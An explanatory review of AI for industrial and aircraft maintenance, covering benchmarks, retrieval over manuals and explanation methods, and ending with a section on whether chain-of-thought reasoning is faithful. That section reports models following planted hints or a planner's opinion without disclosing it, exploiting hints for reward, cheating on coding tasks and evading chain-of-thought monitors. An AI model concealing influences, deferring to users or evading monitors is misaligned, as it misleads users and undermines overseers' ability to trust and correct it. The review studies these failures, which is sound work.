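A public competition on AssetOpsBench showed that a team's ranking can be a poor guide to how well its system handles new equipment. All entrants used LLaMA-3-70B and tried to improve either its planning or the way it carried out a fixed plan. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) compares scores on 11 public tasks with scores on 11 hidden tasks about unfamiliar types of equipment. For the 13 teams that worked on carrying out the plan,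 the two scores were essentially uncorrelated (−0.13). The public leader got 8 public tasks right but only 5 hidden ones, while two teams with 5 correct public tasks got 7 hidden ones right.

With only 13 teams and 11 tasks, chance could explain much of this reshuffling, and a larger test might have found some relation. Planning scores did correlate, at 0.69, though they fell by an average of 11 points in the hidden test. Correcting a scaling error would also have changed the winner. The organisers meant one part of the score to count for 10%, but they entered it on a scale of 0 to 1 while the others ran from 0 to 100, so it had almost no effect.

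Some errors that look like bad reasoning are failures to handle data. In *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations*, Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026) found that failures on AssetOpsBench included invented equipment identifiers, fabricated sensor readings and wrong event counts. They moved the data into a graph database, which stores equipment, sensors and events together with the links between them. GPT-4 then only had to write a query, and the database did the searching and counting. GPT-4's score rose from 65% to 82–83%.

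Mandarapu and Kunkunuru tested their own company's database, so an independent repeat would be useful. Their explanation is still plausible, because language models often miscount items that a database counts reliably. They also reached 99% without a language model, but only by writing rules for this benchmark's types of question. Of the 139 answers, 53 came from rules that did not use the graph. An operator could not expect 99% on its own questions without writing new rules.

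When facts were missing from the data, the system had a language model write them into the database, labelled with their origin. Engineers can use the label to find the facts the model added, but those facts may be wrong. The system answered 81.8% of 88 questions about equipment types that the graph had not previously contained.

In May 2026, Mandarapu and Kunkunuru still cited gpt-4.1's 65% as the best published score for the benchmark's standard set-up, though the model was by then more than a year old. Newer models may do considerably better, but finding out would require testing them on the same tasks, preferably including the hidden ones.

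### Knowing which sensor reveals which fault

Diagnosis depends on knowing the signs of a fault. In *FailureSensorIQ*, Constantinides, Patel and colleagues (2025) turned tables from international standards into 8,296 multiple-choice questions about 10 types of equipment, including motors, pumps and compressors. A question might ask which sensor would give the best early warning of an unbalanced turbine, or which faults a given sensor could not detect.

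OpenAI's o1, the best of the models tested in 2025, answered 60.4% of the 2,667 single-answer questions correctly. Three human experts averaged 60.2% on a selected subset, and the best of them scored 66.2%. These scores are not enough to conclude that o1 had reached expert level, because the experts answered only a subset of the questions and a maintenance engineer at work can consult the standard, inspect the machine and ask a colleague.

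The model's accuracy also depended on how the questions were presented. The researchers reordered and relabelled the options and had another language model rephrase the questions. They report that o1's accuracy fell to 44.2% and llama-4-scout's fell from 54.0% to 24.1%. By another measure in the same paper, o1's accuracy fell by about 11 points rather than 16, so the size of the drop is less certain than its direction. Rephrasing may also have changed the meaning of some questions, which would exaggerate the effect. Much of o1's drop came from choosing a wrong option alongside the right one, which it did on 11.2% of the original questions and 23.6% of the altered ones.

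This weakness would matter in a hangar because technicians may describe the same fault in different words. Two people reporting the same vibration could get different lists of suspect parts. On questions with two correct answers, several recent models chose exactly the right pair less than 21% of the time when they were not told how many answers to pick. Access to outside sources did not solve the problem, and it improved an agent's performance less than Constantinides and colleagues had expected.

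### Answers from aircraft manuals

AI assistants for aircraft maintenance usually rely on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches the manuals and passes the text it finds to a language model, which writes the answer. This process can fail at several points. Suppose a technician asks an assistant for the right procedure for the captain's fluctuating hydraulic pressure in the earlier example.

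The search may return the procedure for a different pump, or the correct page without the warning on the page before it. A better language model may not fix these retrieval errors, because it never receives the text it needs.

An applicability error is harder to notice. Limits and procedures can differ between aircraft models, serial number ranges and manual revisions. The assistant may quote, word for word, a real procedure that applies only to aircraft with an earlier pump, or one that last month's revision replaced. A technician who opens the cited page will find the quoted text there, and will catch the error only by comparing the page's stated applicability with the aircraft on the ramp.

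The language model may also add a step or a tightening torque that appears nowhere in the manual. Comparing the answer with the manual page exposes these additions. Some designers try to prevent them by having the system extract passages instead of writing new text. *Reducing Technician Search Burden* (2026), which presents a retrieval system for the maintenance manual of the Cessna 172 light aircraft, cites earlier work that takes this approach. Extraction protects well against invented steps, but the system can still copy a passage from the wrong revision of the manual.

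Finally, the assistant may find the right pages and quote them correctly, but still diagnose a faulty pump when the problem is the pressure sensor. Comparing its answer with the manual can't reveal this mistake, so someone has to test the sensor.

A single accuracy figure combines these errors, although they need different remedies. *CAMB* (2025), a benchmark for civil aviation maintenance, separates some of them. Its seven tasks include locating the right chapter, matching a fault description to the fault isolation manual and answering questions that follow a fault tree, a branching sequence of possible causes. A model could do well at finding chapters but badly at working through the tree. None of the seven tasks specifically tests whether a model can tell if a procedure applies to a particular serial number or revision.

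Each new function in a maintenance system needs its own accuracy score. *Beyond Maintenance Manual Multimodal RAG* (September 2026) describes a system that retrieves material from the maintenance manual and also suggests which hand tools and special tools the job requires. The suggestion could save time, but the wrong tool can damage the part or its surroundings. A system may find the correct task and still suggest the wrong tool for it, so retrieval accuracy is not evidence that the tool suggestions are correct.

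In *Pre-Flight*, Brooker and Hughes (2026) gave a range of commercial and open models 300 multiple-choice questions on airport ground operations, international and US regulations, and general aviation knowledge. As of June 2026, they found a "substantial and persistent gap below expert level reliability". The questions do not test maintenance manuals, so even a perfect score would not show whether a model can find the right procedure for a particular hydraulic pump.

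## What does an explanation of a model's prediction show?

Suppose a forecasting model puts the risk that a pump will fail within 50 flights at 60%. An engineer can ask for several kinds of explanation, each of which shows something different about the forecast. Feature attribution shows how much each sensor contributed to it. A heatmap shows which parts of an image or recording affected the output most. A counterfactual explanation gives different readings that would have changed the forecast. A model that is interpretable by design needs no separate explanation, because the engineer can follow its whole calculation.

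Attributions, heatmaps and counterfactuals usually come from a second program that probes the model after training, and this program can misrepresent the model. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches what actually produced the output. Faithfulness is separate from accuracy, so a correct forecast can come with an explanation unrelated to how the model produced it. When a forecast is wrong, a faithful explanation shows the bad reason behind it.

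### Dividing a forecast between two sensors

Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP, the best-known attribution method, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP assigns each input, such as a sensor reading, a value for a single prediction. It is based on the Shapley value, which game theory uses to divide a team's winnings among the players. The method adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one changes the prediction.

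With a vibration sensor V and a temperature sensor T, there are only two orders. If *r* is the risk that the model predicts from the sensors in brackets, the attribution to vibration is

φ(V) = ½ [*r*(V) − *r*(neither)] + ½ [*r*(V and T) − *r*(T)]

Say the predicted risk is 10 from neither sensor, 30 from vibration alone, 20 from temperature alone and 60 from both. Then:

- φ(V) = ½ (30 − 10) + ½ (60 − 20) = 10 + 20 = 30
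- φ(T) = ½ (20 − 10) + ½ (60 − 30) = 5 + 15 = 20

The two attributions add up to 50, the difference between the full forecast of 60 and the starting point of 10.

The attributions also don't show how the two readings interact, which a pump engineer would want to know. High vibration alone adds 20 points and high temperature alone adds 10, but together they add 50. The extra 20 points appear only when both readings are high, and the formula splits them equally between the two. A model that always added 30 points for high vibration and 20 for high temperature, whatever the other sensor read, would receive the same attributions.

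A Shapley value of zero can mislead too, because a sensor may affect the prediction in opposite ways that cancel. Suppose vibration raised the predicted risk from 10 to 20 by itself but lowered it from 40 to 30 once the temperature was known. Its Shapley value would be ½ (10) + ½ (−10) = 0. *Null importance* (2026) makes the general point that a zero Shapley value does not imply zero contribution.

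Each added sensor doubles the number of sensor combinations. Twenty sensors have about a million, so software often estimates the values from a sample of them.

### When two sensors carry the same information

The formula requires the risk "from vibration alone", but the model needs both a vibration and a temperature reading, so the software must fill in the missing temperature. It might use a typical temperature from the fleet, or estimate the temperature that usually accompanies this level of vibration. The two approaches give the same result when the sensors vary independently, but their results can differ widely when the sensors don't.

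Suppose two oil-temperature sensors, A and B, always agree. A model uses only A, and its forecast rises from 10 to 60 when the oil is hot. Explanation software divides this 50-point rise between the sensors. If the software replaces missing readings with typical ones, A gets all 50 points. If it infers missing readings from the ones it has, each sensor gets 25, because a hot reading from B implies a hot reading from A. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) works through a similar case and calls the second result misleading, since the model never uses B.

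Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the right choice depends on the application. The first version is "true to the model" and suits someone checking what the model relies on, while the second is "true to the data" and suits someone studying how the readings relate to failures. However, calculating the first version requires giving the model combinations of readings, such as hot oil at A and cold oil at B, that may never have occurred in training, and the model's output for them may be meaningless.

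Suppose that a second model reads only B and a third averages the two sensors. All three give the same forecast as long as the sensors agree, so an accuracy test on normal data could not tell them apart. When missing readings are replaced by typical ones, the first model's forecast is attributed 50 to A and 0 to B, the second's 0 to A and 50 to B, and the third's 25 to each. Each set of attributions correctly describes its model. The difference would matter if sensor B failed, because the failure would affect the second model's forecasts but not the first's.

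In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) retrained models with different random starting points and found that the ranking of inputs by importance was unstable in 68% of 77 public data sets. They also proved that when some inputs are closely correlated, no ranking can simultaneously reflect a single model, stay the same after retraining and put every input in order. They checked the proof by computer, which confirms its logic but doesn't show that its assumptions fit a particular fleet.

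They propose averaging the attributions of 25 or more models and reporting sensors as tied when the data cannot separate them. This suits an engineer asking which group of sensors is informative. It is less useful after an incident, when an investigator wants to know what the one model in service relied on.

Changing the type of model can alter the explanation even more. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, compared models that made identical predictions on 24 data sets from fields such as credit and medicine. In 35.4% of comparisons, the two models' rankings of the inputs had a correlation below 0.5. Models of the same type mostly agreed, and the large disagreements were between types, such as decision trees and linear models. An airline that changed suppliers could therefore see a different sensor named as the main reason for an alert, even if neither the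 pump nor the alerts had changed.

### Why an attribution is not a physical cause

Even a stable and faithful attribution describes the model's calculation, which can make good use of an input that has no effect on the fault. *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) illustrates this with a simplified blood test for diabetes. A patient's glucose starts at 85, rises by 0.4 for every gram of carbohydrate eaten at breakfast, and rises by 40 if the patient has diabetes. A reading of 125 could therefore come from a diabetic who had not eaten or a healthy person who had eaten 100 grams. For a given reading, a good model lowers the predicted risk when breakfast was large. The Shapley value for carbohydrate is then negative, which does not mean that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

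A bearing, likewise, may run hot because it is failing or because the day is hot. A model given both temperatures will predict a lower risk of failure for a hot bearing in a heatwave, so the outside temperature gets a negative attribution even though hot weather doesn't protect the bearing. Martin and Haufe remove the false association by adding a diagram of what causes what to the calculation. Someone has to draw that diagram from knowledge of the machine, because sensor data alone generally isn't enough to determine it.

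*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, lists other common misreadings. One is to assume that raising an input by one unit would change the prediction by the amount of its attribution. In the pump example, the 30 points attributed to vibration reflect the difference between the current reading and a typical one. They don't show how much the prediction would change if vibration rose by another millimetre per second.

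### Where the model responded, and what would change its answer

Heatmaps apply attribution to images, pixel by pixel or patch by patch. The simplest, a saliency map, shows how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Occlusion covers one patch at a time and records how the output changes. Grad-CAM uses the last image-processing layer of a neural network to produce a coarser map of the regions that supported the chosen answer. For sensor recordings, the map usually has time along one axis and the sensors along the other.

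Saliency maps can fail when a model is most certain. Sarpong and Commey give the example of the function 1 − e^(−5*x*), which climbs steeply and then levels off. Between *x* = 0 and *x* = 1 the output rises by 0.993, but the slope at *x* = 1 is only 0.034, so a method that measures only the slope gives the input almost no importance. A severe vibration reading that pushed the forecast close to its maximum could therefore disappear from the map. Integrated Gradients avoids this problem by adding up the slopes along a path from a reference input to the actual one, although the result depends on the reference.

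A heatmap shows where the model responded, but not what it identified the feature as. The inspectors could not have used a bright patch over the mark on the Pratt & Whitney fan blade to tell whether the mark was a crack or a paint flaw.

Counterfactual explanations address a more practical question: "what would need to change for the decision to be different?" (Stefanowski, 2026, *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*). Suppose the pump model raises an alert at a risk of 25 or more, and a missing reading stands for a normal one. Restoring normal vibration would cut the risk from 60 to 20 and clear the alert. Restoring normal temperature would cut it only to 30, so the alert would remain. With a threshold of 40, either change would clear the alert, so the two counterfactuals would be equally valid.

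*Counterfactual Explanation for Auto-Encoder Based Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) tested counterfactual explanations on data from industrial equipment. For 1,338 of 1,350 correctly detected anomalies, the method produced a valid counterfactual, meaning altered data that changed the model's classification. In one case of rotor imbalance, it altered only two vibration signals, while the methods it was compared with altered every signal. Such a short list helps an engineer decide where to look. But the counterfactual only identifies changes to the data, so the engineer still has to work out which physical fault produced the original readings.

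The altered signal must also be one that a machine could produce. Bearing damage tends to show up in particular frequency bands, so changing the signal at only a few isolated moments may create a recording that no machine could produce. *IMFACT* (2026) instead replaces whole oscillating components of the signal. Stefanowski warns that even very similar methods can produce substantially different counterfactuals, and that researchers have no agreed way to choose between them.

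### Testing faithfulness

An explanation that looks sensible to an engineer may still be unfaithful, so researchers test explanations by interfering with the model or its inputs.

**Randomising the model** is the most basic test. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the learned weights of image networks with random numbers, layer by layer, and recalculated the heatmaps. A map that explains what the network learned should change when those weights are randomised. Simple gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps did change. Guided backpropagation produces crisp, persuasive maps, but they hardly changed and resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without any training.

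This early study is better read as a warning than as a permanent list of good and bad methods, because *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depended on the task and that guided backpropagation passed a modified version of the test. *AgroVisNet* (2026) randomised a network that classifies plant diseases, and the network's Grad-CAM maps became nearly uniform. Passing the test shows that a map depends on the trained network, which is a minimum requirement, but the map could still point to the wrong region.

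**Deleting inputs** tests whether the data highlighted by an explanation mattered to the output. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do RUL explanations hold up?*, using forecasts of remaining useful life for the simulated C-MAPSS engines. They ranked every reading in a 30-cycle window by its importance in the explanation and set the top 20% to zero, which is the training average in their scaled data. Over 40 test engines, the forecast moved by an average of 35.8 cycles with Integrated Gradients, 35.3 with occlusion and only 12.6 with attention weights, which are numbers inside a transformer network that some researchers display as explanations.

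Nguyen and colleagues conclude that engineers should use Integrated Gradients or occlusion, rather than attention weights, to identify which sensor influenced a prediction. Their advice against attention weights is sound, because the attention map scored only moments in time, not individual sensors. The size of the gap between attention and the other two methods is harder to interpret, because they tested attention on a different network. They also report no comparison with deleting 20% of the readings at random, so it is unclear how much of the 35-cycle shift came from choosing the right readings and how much from losing a fifth of the data.

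Comparing a heatmap with a random ordering of pixels can overturn a result. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) removed pixels from images of semiconductor wafers, first in the order given by each heatmap and then in random order. The score is lower when the model's confidence falls sooner, so a lower score is better.

| Heatmap and network | Heatmap order | Random order |
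|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, ResNet | 0.486 | 0.498 |
| Grad-CAM, DenseNet | 0.544 | 0.508 |
| Attention rollout, transformer | 0.221 | 0.480 |

Grad-CAM did no better than chance on either network, although it passed the 2018 test. Attention rollout, which combines attention weights across a network's layers, did far better. The comparison used 198 images and one training run, so small differences mean little, but the difference in the last row is unlikely to be luck. Grad-CAM did clearly beat random deletion in *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026), at 0.081 against 0.211. A method's results on photographs of hands are evidently a poor guide to its performance on wafers, so an operator should ask for the test to be run on its own model and images.

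Deleting inputs has a drawback too, because an image full of blank patches is unlike anything in the model's training data, and the output may change for that reason alone. One remedy is to delete the highlighted inputs from the training data as well, train a new model and see whether accuracy falls further than after random deletion. Retraining takes a lot of computation, and it can make a faithful explanation look wrong when sensors duplicate each other. If the original model relied on sensor A, a new model trained without A can use sensor B instead and lose no accuracy.

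**Repeating the explanation** measures its stability. When Nguyen and colleagues added about 5% noise to the engine readings, all three methods ranked the inputs almost as before, with correlations of about 0.98. Attention was as stable as the others, even though deleting its top readings had changed the forecast least, so stability is weak evidence that an explanation is faithful to the model. They then trained a second network that differed only in its random starting point. The two networks' explanations had a correlation of only 0.63 for Integrated Gradients and 0.56 for occlusion. Each set of explanations might still describe its own network well, but a maintenance department may see different sensors highlighted after a routine model update.

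**Planting a known cause** in the training data comes closest to showing whether an explanation is correct. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a network trained to distinguish cars from cats, with a small white square added to the corner of every training picture of a car. On test pictures with the square, the brightest point of the heatmap fell inside it 96% of the time for a saliency map and 100% for Grad-CAM. On pictures without the square, where the network still relied on that corner, the figures were 56% and 92%.

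In a hangar, technicians might circle dents in chalk before photographing them, and a model trained on those photos could learn to detect the chalk. Testers could check for this by adding chalk circles to pictures of undamaged panels and seeing whether the tool marks damage there and whether the heatmap highlights the chalk. This test works only for shortcuts that somebody has thought of. An unsuspected shortcut, such as slightly different lighting in the bay where damaged aircraft park, could affect the whole image and leave no bright spot on the heatmap.

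Testers who plant causes in sensor data need to confirm what the model relies on before they mark an explanation as wrong. *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations* (2026) generates artificial recordings in which the true signal is known, and adds an inferior copy that also helps with prediction. Its answer key leaves out the copy, but a model might have learned to use it, and a faithful explanation would then have to include it. Testers can check this by, for instance, removing the copy and running the model again.

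Different tests of an explanation can also give opposite results. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that three standard measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. The two oil-temperature sensors illustrate how tests can disagree. Suppose a model raises an alert if either sensor, A or B, is hot. Both are hot, but the explanation names only A. Keeping A and deleting everything else preserves the alert, so the explanation passes a test of whether the named evidence is sufficient. Deleting only A also preserves the alert, because B is still hot, so the explanation fails a test of whether the model depended on that evidence.

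Shanklin and colleagues argue that the choice of test should depend on what the explanation claims and how people will use it. An engineer who suspects that sensor A is faulty needs to know whether the model would still raise the alert without that sensor's data, so the deletion test is the relevant one.

### Should a safety-critical model be simple enough to read?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should stop explaining opaque models in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable ones instead. She reasoned that a separate explanation cannot match a complex model everywhere, because if it did, it could replace the model. Some of the explanations must therefore be wrong, and the user cannot tell which. She also disputed the assumption that complex models are always more accurate. Where the inputs are already meaningful quantities, such as temperatures and hours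 since overhaul, a short set of rules or a simple scoring formula is often about as accurate as a complex model. Her case is stronger because many different models can fit the same data equally well, and one of them may be simple.

Her first argument needs some qualification. An exact Shapley value is a correct answer to a narrow question, not an approximation of the model. But it leaves out most of what the model does, as the hidden interaction in the pump forecast shows. An engineer who could read the rule "add 20 points if both vibration and temperature are high" would not need the attribution.

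Maintenance already has models of this kind. Some calculate crack growth or wear from physical laws, and others apply experts' if-then rules. Hamilton and Ali rate both as highly explainable and note that physics-based models do not need large amounts of failure data. But such models are costly to build for complex machines. They also may not cover a failure that nobody anticipated, which is a serious limitation for a part like LN-OJF's planet gear.

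Hybrid systems combine physical models or rules with learned models to get the advantages of both. A physical model can predict the general course of wear while a neural network corrects it using recent sensor data. Rules can also check a learned model automatically. For example, software could reject any forecast in which a fatigue crack gets shorter without a repair. An engineer can read the physical part and the rules, but the network's correction remains opaque, so the limit on its size matters. The physical model largely determines the result if the correction can add only 5% to the calculated life, but the network determines it if the correction can double that life.

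The main reply to Rudin is that simple models cannot do some tasks. Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, write that black-box networks outperform interpretable substitutes and can find relationships in complex data that classical theory does not capture. This argument is strongest for images and raw signals. A single pixel in an X-ray of a turbine blade means nothing, and no short list of rules about pixels could separate a crack from a scratch in every position and light. Vinuesa and colleagues favour combining explanation methods with causal reasoning, but they warn that explanations can create a false sense of understanding and also need testing.

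For images, Rudin also proposed networks that compare parts of a picture with stored examples, so that a user can see which example a region resembles. Stefanowski reports that 148 survey respondents preferred explanations from one such network, ProtoPNet, for most pictures of animals. Their preference is not evidence that the comparisons were faithful, and an inspector would still have to judge whether the similarities the network measured were relevant to cracks. For vibration, engineers can often calculate the energy at the frequencies that a damaged bearing is known to produce and give those few numbers to a simple model.

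The disagreement therefore depends largely on how many faults each kind of model misses, which an operator can measure. The operator can train a simple model and a complex one for the same task and compare their misses on equipment that wasn't in the training data. If the simple model misses no more faults, there is little reason to accept an opaque one. If the complex model finds cracks that the simple one misses, rejecting it would leave cracked parts in service, so it is better to use it with stronger testing and independent inspection. Explanations can't replace that testing, because they don't show how often the model is wrong.

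### What an engineer can conclude

In the pump example, the explanation attributes 30 points to vibration and 20 to temperature. If the explanation method has passed tests on this version of the model, the engineer can conclude that the forecast depended on those two readings, compared with whatever the software treats as normal. The engineer then has good reason to check the vibration sensor and its mounting first, then the bearing. The explanation does not establish that the bearing is damaged, that vibration is the cause or that the 60% figure is right. A loose sensor could produce the same readings and attributions.

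Explanations are more useful for finding a bad reason than for confirming a good one. If the heatmap for a supposed dent centres on a chalk circle, the engineer can wipe off the chalk, take another photograph and run the tool again. If the tool no longer reports a dent, it was responding to the chalk, and its other results from that hangar are suspect. A heatmap centred on the dent is much weaker evidence that the tool is reliable, because it may still misjudge the next dent. Experiments with users can test whether people use explanations this way or simply trust a system more when it provides them.

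An explanation also offers little protection against a missed fault. Most systems explain the alerts they raise, and nobody asks why they raised none for thousands of other components. An engineer could request an explanation for a gearbox with no alert and learn which readings kept the predicted risk low. But if the sensors never registered the crack, as appears to have happened on G-REDL, even a perfectly faithful explanation would list normal readings from a failing gearbox.

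## Does a language model's written reasoning show how it reached its answer?

Many language models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This often improves their answers to problems with several steps, and developers now train some models to reason at length. The text can look like an engineer's working, so a planner may be tempted to accept a recommendation after checking the reasoning.

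The planner can ask separately whether the text's argument is sound, whether its factual claims are supported, and whether it is faithful. The argument is sound if its conclusion follows from its steps, the claims are supported if they agree with the manual, sensor data and records, and the text is faithful if it reports what actually influenced the answer. A planner with the right documents can check soundness and support by reading, but not faithfulness, because the text can omit an influence without leaving a visible gap.

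### A sound argument that leaves out the deciding influence

In the gearbox case, suppose the planner writes, "I think this inspection can wait 50 hours. Do you agree?" The assistant writes in its reasoning that vibration has been steady and is well below the limit in the current manual, and that the maintenance programme allows the interval to vary by 50 hours. It concludes that nothing in the data or the programme rules out the delay. The planner checks every statement, finds them all correct and agrees that the conclusion follows.

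Now suppose the assistant would have recommended an immediate inspection from the same data if the planner had sounded worried about the gearbox. In that case, the planner's opinion decided the answer. The argument is sound and correctly cited, but it is unfaithful because it doesn't mention that opinion.

The argument may be sound whatever led the assistant to it, so the omission may do no harm this time, though it matters more for the next case. A planner who believes that vibration decided the answer will expect a different recommendation when vibration rises, but the assistant may argue for waiting again. An assistant that favours the planner's view may also leave out evidence against it, such as a metal particle that technicians found in the oil last month.

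Conversely, an assistant that openly used last year's vibration limit would be faithful but wrong.

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set four conditions for written reasoning to be faithful. Each step should affect the answer, the answer should depend on the reasoning, the text should disclose every critical influence, and the steps should be logically sound. They relax the last condition because the model's actual reasoning may have been unsound. They also describe a case in which a model calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value, 13, without mentioning the change. Anyone who followed the written steps would get a different answer.

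### Experiments with planted hints

Researchers usually can't see what influenced an answer, so they plant an influence and check whether the written reasoning mentions it. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice examples in which the correct option always had the same letter. The models often chose that letter on the next question, even when it was wrong. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%, according to Barez and colleagues, and the written explanations never mentioned the pattern.

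In its 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, gave reasoning models exam questions with and without one of six types of hint. When a hint changed a model's answer, the researchers checked whether the written reasoning acknowledged the hint. Overall, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%.

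The Anthropic researchers also trained models with rewards for correct final answers, but disclosure improved only modestly and then levelled off. When such training led models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned this in their reasoning less than 2% of the time. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports these figures and repeats the design on 12 newer or comparable models whose weights anyone can download.

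Young asked language models 498 questions, first without a hint and then with each of six hints, all of which pointed to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases, a model switched to the hinted answer. The share of those cases in which the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, depending on the model. The number of active parameters explained little of the difference.

DeepSeek-R1's disclosure rate was 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice its rate in Anthropic's. Young's hints were more explicit, the judging was looser, and the hosted model may have changed between the tests. Even on the same set of answers, the average rate across all models was 69.7% with one automated judge and 82.6% with another method. A disclosure rate therefore depends on the model, the hints and the judge, so an operator can't apply it to a maintenance assistant.

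Models acknowledged some kinds of hint more often than others. When a supposedly leaked answer key changed their answer, they acknowledged it 79.4% of the time. The rate was 53.9% for a professor's opinion and 35.5% for a claim that the model had chosen the same answer before. A technician can give hints like the last two by writing that the chief engineer suspects the pump, or by pasting in the assistant's diagnosis from the previous shift.

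Many users see only the final answer, which shows even less about how the model reached it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) reports a keyword search of 10,506 cases in which models gave the wrong answer that a hint had suggested.

| Where hint-related words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

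Keyword counts are rough, because a model can paraphrase a hint, and words such as "source" and "consistent" can appear for other reasons. Still, the gap between reasoning and answer is large. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in its reasoning in 93% of its cases but in none of its 819 answers. A planner who reads only the final summary could miss an influence that appears in the reasoning.

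One remedy is to tell the model to disclose hints. Mehta (2026) tried this with 11 models in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* and counted every response as reporting a hint when there was one, but also 68.2% of responses when there was none. The scoring looked for words such as "hint" and "notice", so it may have counted a sentence like "I notice no hints" as a report, which would inflate both figures. The instruction also lowered accuracy by 15.9 percentage points and made models follow misleading hints more often. Telling models only that someone was monitoring their reasoning made no clear difference.

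### Omission or misrepresentation?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that researchers wrongly treat every omitted hint as unfaithfulness. A short text can't describe everything that happens in a large network, so it may leave things out and still be accurate about what it includes.

They tested this on small models by generating many responses to the same question. When the hint came from a professor, one model had almost a 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. Extra attempts barely raised that chance when the hint was hidden in formatting or in a pattern of black squares. They also replaced the reasoning with three dots. In many settings, this changed more than 20% of the answers whose reasoning had omitted the hint, which means the reasoning had contributed to those answers.

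This objection is a good reason not to dismiss a chain of thought as decoration just because it omits a hint. It is less helpful to a planner, who normally reads one response rather than 16. If the chain of thought doesn't mention that the planner's own opinion influenced the answer, it can mislead the planner as badly as a false account would.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's written explanations help other models predict what it will do, although some explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) points out that most tests measure faithfulness over many responses, so they don't show whether a particular response is faithful. Even if 90% of explanations were faithful on a planner's own type of question, that rate would not show the planner which recommendations left something out.

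### Can reading the reasoning still catch problems?

Monitorability is how well a person or program can detect a model's behaviour, or what influenced it, from its reasoning and other records. It is less demanding than faithfulness. If the gearbox reasoning included "the planner wants 50 hours", this would be a useful warning even if the rest described the calculation badly.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, gives two reasons why monitoring a model's written reasoning can work. First, models sometimes cannot reach an answer without writing out their reasoning. A transformer, the usual design for language models, performs a limited number of successive steps before it produces each word or part of a word, so for a longer calculation it has to write down intermediate results and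 use them as working memory. Second, models often write out their reasoning even when they could answer without it.

The model may not need written reasoning as working memory to assess the gearbox, because comparing a vibration reading with a limit takes few steps. Its written reasoning may therefore leave out whatever decided the answer. Korbak and colleagues likewise warn that harmless-looking reasoning is not strong evidence of safety when a model could do the task without writing.

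They call the opportunity "fragile" because training can remove it. If developers reward only correct answers, the written reasoning may gradually become less readable. If developers reward reasoning that looks good, it may reflect the model's decisions less accurately. A vendor that trained a maintenance assistant to write reasoning that engineers like could therefore make that reasoning less informative.

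Later in 2025, Guan and colleagues at OpenAI published three types of monitorability test. As *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) describes them, the tests ask whether a monitor can find evidence of:

- the effect of a change that testers made to the model's input or environment
- a valid route to a correct answer
- a property of the model's behaviour that testers have established separately, such as cheating on an impossible coding task.

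*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) reports that Guan and colleagues found longer reasoning generally easier to monitor. Testing the effect of a changed input is closest to the planner's problem, because testers could change the opinion in the request and see whether a monitor detects the opinion's influence.

By September 2026, OpenAI had reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra that monitorability had fallen compared with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was better at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. In adversarial tests, it could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors.

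Astra's system card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reports significantly lower monitorability "across most output token lengths". Astra generally did worse even at the same output length, so shorter reasoning alone would not explain the decline.

OpenAI adds that its findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This result is less reassuring if the system that raised the flags relied on the models' written reasoning. OpenAI concludes that developers need auditing methods that go beyond the chain of thought.

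Future model designs could make the problem worse. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped transformers, which pass data through the same layers repeatedly and can therefore do more computation before writing anything. Several safety experts told the magazine that they were less worried about Astra than about other companies extending the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps. This is a forecast, but a maintenance operator already has reason to retest monitorability whenever the underlying model changes.

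### Evidence from inside the model

Researchers can also study a model's activations, the numbers that pass through its network as it produces an answer. This gives them evidence that does not depend on what the model writes about itself.

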